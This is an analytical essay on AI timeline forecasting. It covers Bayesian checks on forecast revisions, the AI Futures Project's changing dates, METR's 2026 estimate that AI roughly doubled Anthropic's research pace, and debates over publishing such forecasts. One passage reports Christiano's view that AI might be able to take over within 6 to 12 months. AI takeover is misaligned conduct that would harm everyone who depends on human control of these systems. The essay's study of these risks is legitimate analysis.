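For someone who follows Bayes' rule from a correct starting point, movement (the sum of squared changes in the probability p) equals the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), on average. Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 30%, then 60%, 40% and 70%. The movement is 0.26, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. One such series could be bad luck, since evidence sometimes points in different directions. If movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average across many forecasts, the forecaster is overreacting to news. Movement that is too small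 on average suggests that they are reacting too little.

Movement can't be negative, so uncertainty should fall on average. When a reader asked whether a year of data would make the date of AC less uncertain, the AI Futures Project replied that in expectation it should, "or else we're messing something up".

The group's record is too short for the test, and most of the figures it has publicised are medians. One usable pair comes from a reader of the August update, who noted on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, a negligible movement of 0.0004. The probability fell while his median for AC moved earlier, so a median can give the wrong impression of how the chance of an early arrival has changed.

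### Choosing the next questions in advance

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method called conditional trees for finding early questions worth watching. Experts suggest events that could happen in the next few years. For each event, forecasters estimate how likely it is, and how likely the final outcome would be if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers then prefer the questions whose answers would change the forecast most. Each answer leads to a new branch, where a different question may be the most useful.

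A simple score is the expected squared movement,

P(yes) × (forecast if yes − forecast now)² + P(no) × (forecast if no − forecast now)².

The table applies it to three invented questions for someone who gives AC a 40% chance by the end of 2028.

| Early question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will time horizons keep doubling every four months for another year? | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.010 |
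| Will a leading company move most of its engineers off coding within a year? | 10% | 85% | 35% | 0.0225 |
| Will a particular company lead a popular ranking at the end of the year? | 50% | 41% | 39% | 0.0001 |

A question that settled the matter completely would score 0.24. The question about engineers scores more than twice as much as the one about horizons, even though its answer will probably be no, so a forecaster who looked only for questions with uncertain answers would choose badly. The estimates, weighted by probability, must also average to the current forecast (here, 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 35% = 40%), which makes it harder to claim that every possible result would support the same view.

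Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people may expect human-level AI late either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. If benchmark progress is fast, people who expected it to be slow should revise their forecasts a lot, while people who distrust benchmarks should revise theirs very little. A question about how well AI does real work would be more useful for the second group.

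Kokotajlo's December announcement included an informal list of this kind. He would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends continued at the same pace or faster, because he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would treat fourfold revenue growth in 2026 as evidence for an earlier date, and twofold growth or less as evidence for a later one. He also wanted a reliable series of coding-uplift studies. In April he gave a similar list in reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's update, and added that he would move to much shorter timelines if the METR trend were very obviously superexponential.

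Lists like this make later revisions easier to judge, because the forecaster has committed to the direction of each update before seeing the result. They would be more useful with probabilities attached, because readers could then check the size of an update as well as its direction.

### The revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

The most consistent record of the group's views is its medians for AGI, by which it means TED-AI.

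| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Published with *AI 2027* |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a discussion with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and the METR trial in which AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
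| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Comparing the most likely year in one forecast with the median in a later one can suggest a revision that never happened or exaggerate a real one. Some newspapers compared *AI 2027*'s most likely year, 2027, with Kokotajlo's later median of December 2030, which overstated the change by about a year.

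**In December 2025**, the model's forecast changed more than either forecaster's opinion did. With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model predicted one in December 2031, three to five years later. The group broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

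| Change | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other parameter estimates | 0.4 years | Judgement |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year | Judgement |
| Less benefit from AI research help before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Structure, including a bug fix |
| Experiments also need computing power | 1 year | Structure |

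Only about an eighth of the delay came from new data about AI's progress. The two-year part of the delay was partly due to a hidden assumption about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the new model, the boost fades as improvements become harder to find.

Both models forecast the same milestone, so the gap between them doesn't come from a change of definition. Under the new model, the superhuman coder had only a 9% chance of arriving before the old model's median, which shows that the old distribution had included little of the uncertainty about model structure. Lifland had partly allowed for this by setting his own median later than the old model's. By December he had already seen the new model's early results, so the finished version hardly changed his median for AGI.

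**April 2026.** Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved to mid-2030 from what the group now described as early 2032, though in December he had given mid-2032. The group listed four reasons:

- It switched to METR's updated time horizons.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.
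- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Only the second item consists entirely of results for new models. METR's update also changed the scores of old models, though the models themselves had not changed. The shorter doubling time was a judgement based on the updated scores, the new results and a further look at existing data. At the new pace, ten doublings take 40 months instead of 55. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, and less if later doublings are faster.

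Opus 4.6 influenced the forecast by adding a point to the trend, supporting a faster doubling time and leading Kokotajlo to lower the threshold. Using the model in all three ways is legitimate if it was more useful in real work than its time horizon suggested. If he was impressed by the same long tasks METR had measured, he counted some of the evidence twice.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Kokotajlo's median had been about 26 months away in April and was 15 months away in August. Four months of that 11-month drop came from the passage of time, and about seven came from the revision.

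This time, most of the listed changes were to the structure of the model, and they didn't all move the forecasts in the same direction. The forecasters added uplift and revenue as ways to date AC, and began simulating training runs, which slowed the modelled take-off. They also corrected an assumption that progress in 2026 was no faster than humans alone could have made it, which would have put AC too early. Kokotajlo then moved his date one month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The group had estimated 65% in April, but it had since changed which predictions it scored, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

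The definition also changed, because all the forecasts now assumed no deliberate slowdown. This moved the date earlier for any forecaster who had previously allowed for a slowdown, even if they had learned nothing new about AI, but not for those who had always ignored the possibility. The group didn't estimate the size of this effect, so nobody can separate it from the rest of the August revision.

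OpenAI's Astra, which was not yet public, did not affect the August forecasts. The group explained that its model already accounts for stronger AIs arriving every few months. A new record is evidence for an earlier date only if it comes sooner or is better than the forecast implied.

These revisions did little to settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their medians for AC were a little over two years apart in December, about two years in April and 26 months in August. The new evidence was mostly about how fast AI was improving, and both responded to it in much the same way. They still disagreed about how far AI had to go and how much to trust the model, and another few months of the same trends could provide little evidence on either question. All the forecasters moved to a likely SAR in 2027 only in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues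 called very unexpected.

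## Revising after evidence the model thought unlikely

In August 2026, the fastest of the AI Futures Project's three forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. On 5 November, METR published evidence that AI was speeding up progress by roughly that much at Anthropic. After a result like this, a forecaster has to decide how much of the mismatch comes from the model's settings, its structure or the measurement, because each implies a different revision.

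### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to prepare METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. The scores covered three unreleased models, which, according to The Indian Express, finished training between July and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

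METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x, and its staff disagreed among themselves.

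METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

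The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of error. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4x, just outside the interval. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

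Earlier scores that were too low could greatly exaggerate an acceleration, because it is measured as the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one. Suppose the index appeared to rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards. If the true earlier rate was 13, the acceleration was about 1.5x rather than 1.9x, even though the recent measurements were correct.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani explain another of METR's caveats, that the acceleration may apply only to tasks a computer or language model can grade, and not to "messy" work. METR also gave reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects on real work.

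The staff surveys add little evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the informal polls behind the twelvefold productivity figure very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

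Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

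Zvi thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but the redactions are weak evidence for it. Anthropic would have wanted to hide its methods whether those methods made progress 1.3 times or three times as fast, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### From a doubling to 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings imply an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x. Two simple calculations lead to about that number. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed in the 1.9x measurement, its contribution is

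1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, to a doubling. The other causes contribute the remaining factor of about 1.15.

The next table uses the first calculation to show how much the result depends on METR's two uncertain numbers.

| Overall acceleration | AI responsible for 50% | AI responsible for 80% |
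|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x (all developers' models) | 1.2x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 3x | 2x | 2.6x |

According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. The figure for all developers' models would have been close to that range, so a forecaster's surprise depends partly on whether Anthropic's models alone are the right comparison.

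Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7x acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The comparison assumes that AI progress in general sped up as much as the rise in benchmark scores did, which METR was careful not to claim.

### Filtering the simulations

To use METR's result, Lifland and colleagues kept the August version of the AI Futures Model and its ranges of settings but discarded the simulations that didn't match a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026. The remaining simulations gave the new forecast, with a median of February 2027 for SAR.

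A faster pace alone would not bring the date so close. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, about 26 months after METR's report. Even if that forecast had assumed no help from AI, working 1.7 times as fast would shorten the 26 months to 15, moving the date to early 2028. The forecast did assume some help, so the saving would be smaller.

The rest of the change comes from what the filter implies about today's AI. In the remaining simulations, AI usually already had good research taste in September 2026, and in the median simulation its taste matched a median researcher's. It therefore had much less progress left to make, and further automation also keeps increasing the pace in these simulations.

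The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by 1.2x in May. This made the SAR forecast later because simulations that match only the November figure of 1.7x typically have faster growth than the two figures imply, so requiring both removes many of the most explosive ones. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is still fast, since the part of the speed-up above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months.

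Adding conditions also leaves fewer simulations. If 4% of 10,000 simulations pass the first test and 5% of those pass the second, only 20 remain. The median then depends on a few unusual combinations of settings. Running more simulations would give a smoother answer, but the forecasters would still be relying on a part of the model they had thought very unlikely.

### Allowing for an uncertain measurement

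Filtering the simulations treats the measurement as nearly exact. If the measurement is noisy, applying Bayes' rule means keeping every simulation and multiplying its weight by the probability that METR would have reported its result if that simulation were true. The table shows the results for an invented forecast in which 4% of simulations have a speed-up of at least 1.7x. The errors are standard deviations around the true value.

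| Speed-up in the simulation | Weight in August | After a sharp filter | Typical error of 0.15 | Typical error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 45% | 0% | Under 1% | 17% |
| 1.3x | 35% | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| 1.5x | 16% | 0% | 61% | 35% |
| 1.7x | 3% | 100% | 28% | 8% |
| 2x | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

With an error of 0.3, the most likely speed-up is 1.3x, because many more simulations started near 1.3x than near 1.7x and METR could plausibly have overestimated by that much. An error of 0.3 is not extreme, since METR's range of 1.3x to 3x becomes about 1.2x to 2.6x if AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up.

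Noise also makes the result less surprising. In the example, the true speed-up has a 4% chance of being at least 1.7x, but with an error of 0.3, METR has an 11% chance of reporting at least 1.7x. The "less than 4%" in the August forecast was also a probability for the true pace, so a report like METR's would have been more likely.

A sharp filter relies too much on the measurement, but reweighting alone can rely too much on the old distribution. It pulls the answer back towards the August forecast, which may have given too little weight to rapid progress. A forecaster should use a realistic error for the measurement and also check whether another model would have predicted the result better.

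### Wrong settings or a wrong model

The filter can select only among explanations the model already contains. It will find the settings that best fit a 1.7x speed-up even if the model leaves out the real cause.

Suppose a forecaster put 90% weight on the model, which gave METR's result a 4% chance, and 10% on a rival, which gave it a 40% chance. The combined chance of the result was 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%. The rival contributed 4 percentage points of that, so its weight rises to 4 / 7.6, or about 53%. If the rival had started with 1% weight, its weight would rise to only about 9%.

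The rival model could predict rapid progress on Anthropic's index without predicting an earlier SAR. For example, it might assume that AI greatly speeds up work that a computer can check but does little for the rest of research. If the filtered model gives SAR a 90% chance by the end of 2027 and this rival gives 30%, the combined forecast is about 58%, rather than the 90% a forecaster would get from the filtered model alone.

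Other rival models would imply earlier dates. For example, experiments might need less computing power than the AI Futures Model assumes, in which case faster coding would speed up research more. The surprise alone doesn't favour either kind of rival model.

Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's settings and the model itself. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerned coding by AI close to AC. They also inferred that each additional point on the capabilities index had recently been raising AI's effect on software research by a larger factor than before. Anyone who assumed a constant factor would have missed this increase.

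How close SAR is depends a lot on whether the speed-up comes mainly from coding or from research taste. If it comes mainly from coding, Anthropic may soon need many more chips to turn further coding gains into faster progress, and SAR could still be some way off. If AI is already choosing experiments about as well as a typical researcher, as in the median filtered simulation, SAR is much closer.

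P-Zero and METR's test of AI-designed evaluations give mixed evidence about AI's research taste. McCandlish also wrote that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That conclusion is consistent with AI having the taste of a median researcher, but it gives little reason to think AI is close to replacing the best researchers.

Forecasters could test the filtered model on evidence not used for filtering. They might keep the simulations that match May's 1.2x and see how often those predict November's 1.7x. They could also check whether the simulations that match November have realistic time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. If the simulations match METR's figure only by getting those other measures badly wrong, the model's structure is probably flawed.

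### Simpler extrapolations and the November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered model with simpler methods of dating SAR.

| Method | Estimate for SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November condition only | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain settings |
| Effect of each index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
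| Levels of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027, if software progress can keep accelerating without more chips |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line extrapolation of taste assumes that progress continues at its recent pace and that more automation doesn't speed it up. This makes it easier to defend than the filtered model. It still needs an estimate of how good AI's taste is today, and the forecasters used the filtered simulations to judge which estimates were plausible, so the extrapolation is not a fully independent check.

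The index-point method gives December 2027 if the forecaster believes the staff's reports of their own uplift, and July 2027 if the forecaster assumes there was no meaningful automation a year earlier. Rejecting the optimistic self-reports makes the date earlier because the whole speed-up must then have happened within one year. A forecaster who doubts the self-reports should also consider that the present speed-up may be smaller.

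For the automation method, the forecasters used an Anthropic graph showing how much of the company's research AI was doing at each level of independence. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, used the same data. He expected Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thought near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Extending the graph this way assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If researchers hand over the easiest tasks first, progress will slow near the end.

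Most of these six methods would give later dates if Anthropic's recent progress turned out to be temporary, and two depend on self-reports. Their agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

In their overall forecasts, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of the authors expected SAR in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. METR's report was the largest influence on these forecasts, but not the only one. In a post that Zvi quoted, Lifland wrote that his median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

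The two forecasts together imply very short later stages. Suppose "likely" means a 70% chance of SAR in 2027. If TED-AI can't arrive without SAR, a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028 means it follows SAR within the same year half the time, and a 65% chance means it does so 93% of the time. METR measured progress at a company where humans still directed the research, so its report is much better evidence about the date of SAR than about how quickly TED-AI would follow.

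### Late updating and overreaction

Anthropic had already published some of the evidence. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a 1.97x acceleration from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the private version, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration.

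Outsiders couldn't see the private version, but they could read the documentation Anthropic published with its models. About six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 then gave about 1.7x. These figures are for total acceleration, while the AI Futures Project's 1.7x is for AI's contribution. METR got a higher number by adding newer, unreleased models.

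Zvi, who thought that other forecasters should have reacted months earlier, therefore made only minor changes to his own forecast.

An outside check has some value, especially for a company about to sell shares to the public. But METR used Anthropic's data and index, so it contributed mainly by checking the analysis and looking for other explanations. The August report also shows that a company can publish a figure that is too low, so forecasters shouldn't have assumed that any error would be an exaggeration.

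Suppose someone's probability of SAR by the end of 2027 rose from 15% to 55%. If METR's report caused the whole change, Bayes' rule requires the report to be about seven times as likely if SAR arrives by then as if it doesn't. If Anthropic's earlier documents had already justified 35%, a ratio of about 2.3 would be enough. A ratio of seven is hard to defend for a noisy measurement that largely continued a published trend.

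Part of the delay may be due to publication dates. The AI Futures Project published its previous forecast on 16 August, before the documentation for Opus 5.5 appeared, and did not publish another until 10 November. Readers can't tell how much its forecasters had changed their minds in between.

Zvi also worried that some people were going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He gave SAR in 2027 a little less than a 50% chance and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed down. He pointed out that under exponential progress, a small error in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date. His two criticisms are compatible, since a forecaster can revise a forecast too late and then by too much.

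Christiano's reaction was among the strongest. In his interview with Patel, he said, according to Zvi, that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Patel also revised his forecasts. Several respected people changed their minds at once, but largely in response to the same report, so their revisions provide little independent confirmation.

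The November forecasts also conflict with Naam's data on real work at OpenAI and Google, and he argues that the gap is widening. His evidence is consistent with METR's measurement, which covers well-specified tasks at Anthropic, but it counts against inferring an early SAR from faster progress on those tasks. Comparable data on how well AI does messy research at Anthropic would help settle the matter.

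### Evidence after the report

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. An explanation of how the company separated AI's contribution from other causes would be more useful than another estimate of the total, because the 80% figure is the weakest number in the 1.7x calculation.

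Evidence from other companies would help show whether Anthropic is unusual. therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning the use of AI to improve its own successors. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said two weeks later that he expected further acceleration over the next year. Neither statement includes a rate to compare with METR's.

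In *AI #195*, Zvi reported on 19 November that OpenAI had released graphs of its research acceleration, and that its new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He thought we might have superintelligent AI researchers within a year, but added, "We also might not." The equal scores show that the two companies had reached a similar level, but don't show whether they were improving at the same rate.

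A week later, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published how its models' perplexity had improved over time during pretraining, the first and most general phase of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI asked other companies to publish the same data and proposed using it to monitor the pace of progress. The measure doesn't depend on a set of graded tasks, so it avoids one weakness of Anthropic's index. But it misses improvements from later training, and it can't show whether AI or human researchers were responsible for the improvements it does measure.

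If several companies showed a similar acceleration on measures like this, METR's result would be much less likely to come from an error in Anthropic's old scores. If only Anthropic showed it, a forecaster should give more weight to the possibility that Anthropic had been catching up.

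## Accuracy so far and responsible use

*AI 2027* contained enough dated numbers for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario for each number. They put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the first method because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider less central than measures of what AI can do. The grade depends a lot on the weights, though their choice made the scenario look worse and so is hardly evidence of bias.

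| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the forecast began, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Flaws in the test may explain part of the shortfall. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. That is 16% of the test, so an AI that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%, though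 the best AI in mid-2025 was still well short of that.

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the authors' public graph, but that curve contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's schedule. A strict grader would use the public curve, because it is the one readers saw.

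In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. It left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions because they were old, which removed the SWE-bench miss and probably raised the estimate. The scenario's biggest error by then was overestimating how prominent AI would become in public opinion, since the survey the group had chosen showed no change. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and the group saw no sign of that.

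The authors wrote these predictions, chose how to measure them and graded the results. They published a spreadsheet of the numerical results, so anyone can redo that part of the grading. The qualitative grades are harder to check. One reader asked how the authors could grade the size of the leader's lead without naming the leader. Another, who had reviewed the scenario in November 2025, would have put its pace at 75–80%.

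A single figure for pace can also be a poor guide to the measure that matters most. The scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February the authors judged that AI's help with research was behind schedule, but by November they estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. Software is only part of that progress, so the software speed-up must be larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress through software alone requires software to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If the gains scale in proportion, 1.7x overall requires about 2 to 2.4 times, which is ahead of the scenario. If the November estimate is right, the measure most relevant to take-off went from behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months.

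### What panels of forecasters expected

Epoch AI analysed a larger set of forecasts for 2025, from 421 people who were mostly early in their careers and had some experience of AI.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
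| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Respondents did well on most benchmarks and much worse on revenue and public concern. An outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue error. But even if they had started from the right figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19 billion.

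People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later, so the 2025 results give little reason to prefer either group's dates. Accurate forecasts for one year also don't guarantee accurate forecasts for the next. Cotra came third out of the 421 forecasters, but by March 2026 she already thought her new forecasts for software were much too cautious.

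In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records) how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow over a two-year period by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

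The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this one observation would remove most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. The forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

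These forecasts and METR's later finding of a doubling at Anthropic use different baselines, so they must be converted before they can be compared. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index had risen about 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If Anthropic then sped up by another factor of 1.9, it was moving at about 3.6 times the earlier pace. METR's lower figure of 1.4x, which includes other developers' models, gives 2.7 times. This crude calculation assumes that the index tracks effective compute and that the pace just before April 2024 was typical of the previous six years. The pilot's test also requires two years of such growth, and METR measured one. Still, the 8% forecast now looks too low, and the 20% forecast probably does too.

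Other specialists made the same mistake. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The pilot's main scenario also had progress accelerating after AI matched top researchers, but at Anthropic the acceleration began while AI was still mainly assisting people.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so their unconditional median would be after 2050.

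The institute surveyed the panel in April and May, before most of the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic appeared. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because an expert who underestimated progress on benchmarks could still be right to expect a long gap between passing them and doing every professional's job.

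### Untested stages

Nearly everything that forecasters have been able to grade happened before automated coding. A forecaster who expects take-off to last one year and another who expects ten could make identical predictions for 2025 and 2026, so perfect accuracy in those years would be no evidence about which is right. Skill at extending measured trends also may not carry over to the later stages, since forecasters date those largely by guesswork.

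Success in forecasting the early stage would be stronger evidence about the later one if the same mechanism drove both. The AI Futures Model includes such a mechanism, because in it AI's help with research grows continuously from the present into take-off. METR's measurement was the first good test of that part of the model. But a speed-up as large as the one METR measured was very unlikely under the August forecasts, so the result doesn't count as a success for the forecasters' superintelligence dates.

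The pilot study shows that forecasters can agree about one stage and still disagree widely about the next. Participants estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. With so few participants, these medians are uncertain, and METR calls them only suggestive, but a 36-fold difference is unlikely to come from sampling alone.

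### Whether to publish dates

Besides criticizing the *AI 2027* timelines model itself, titotal objected to using such models for important decisions. As a physicist, he expects a model to have a strong theoretical justification or successful tests against data before anyone relies on it, and he thought this one had neither. He declined to offer his own dates because he thought they would only make people overconfident. He recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warned against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

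The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a related argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory, or someone's judgement. They argued that human extinction caused by AI has no good precedent or adequate theory, and that nobody can check whether a forecaster's judgement is reliable for such events. They concluded that governments should not use these probabilities to justify restrictive policies, and should prefer measures that help even if the risk is small.

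They were writing about the probability of extinction, and their objection applies to some forecasts of dates more than others. It has little force against a one-year forecast of coding ability, which can draw on several data series and a record of past forecasts. But it is a strong objection to estimates of the time from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence, because forecasters extrapolated those from eight people's opinions about human researchers.

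Published dates are also easy to misreport. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described the AI Futures Project's revised forecast as a delay of about three years to a "doom timeline", with superintelligence now expected in 2034. The article quoted Kokotajlo saying that his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out, and it mentioned his uncertainty. But a reader could easily conclude that AI progress had slowed by three years, when most of the change in the model's dates came from better modelling. The AI Futures Project published a post on 27 January to correct common misunderstandings.

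In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo defended publishing the model. They said they had never asked people to trust it completely, but that combining a model with intuition is better than relying on intuition, or "vibes", alone. They compared *AI 2027* to the war games that armed forces use to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict the course of a war.

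Lifland's example was someone deciding whether to go to law school, which has a large initial cost and pays off over decades. A person who ignores AI when making this choice is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before graduation may still go, but can explain the decision and change it if the estimate changes.

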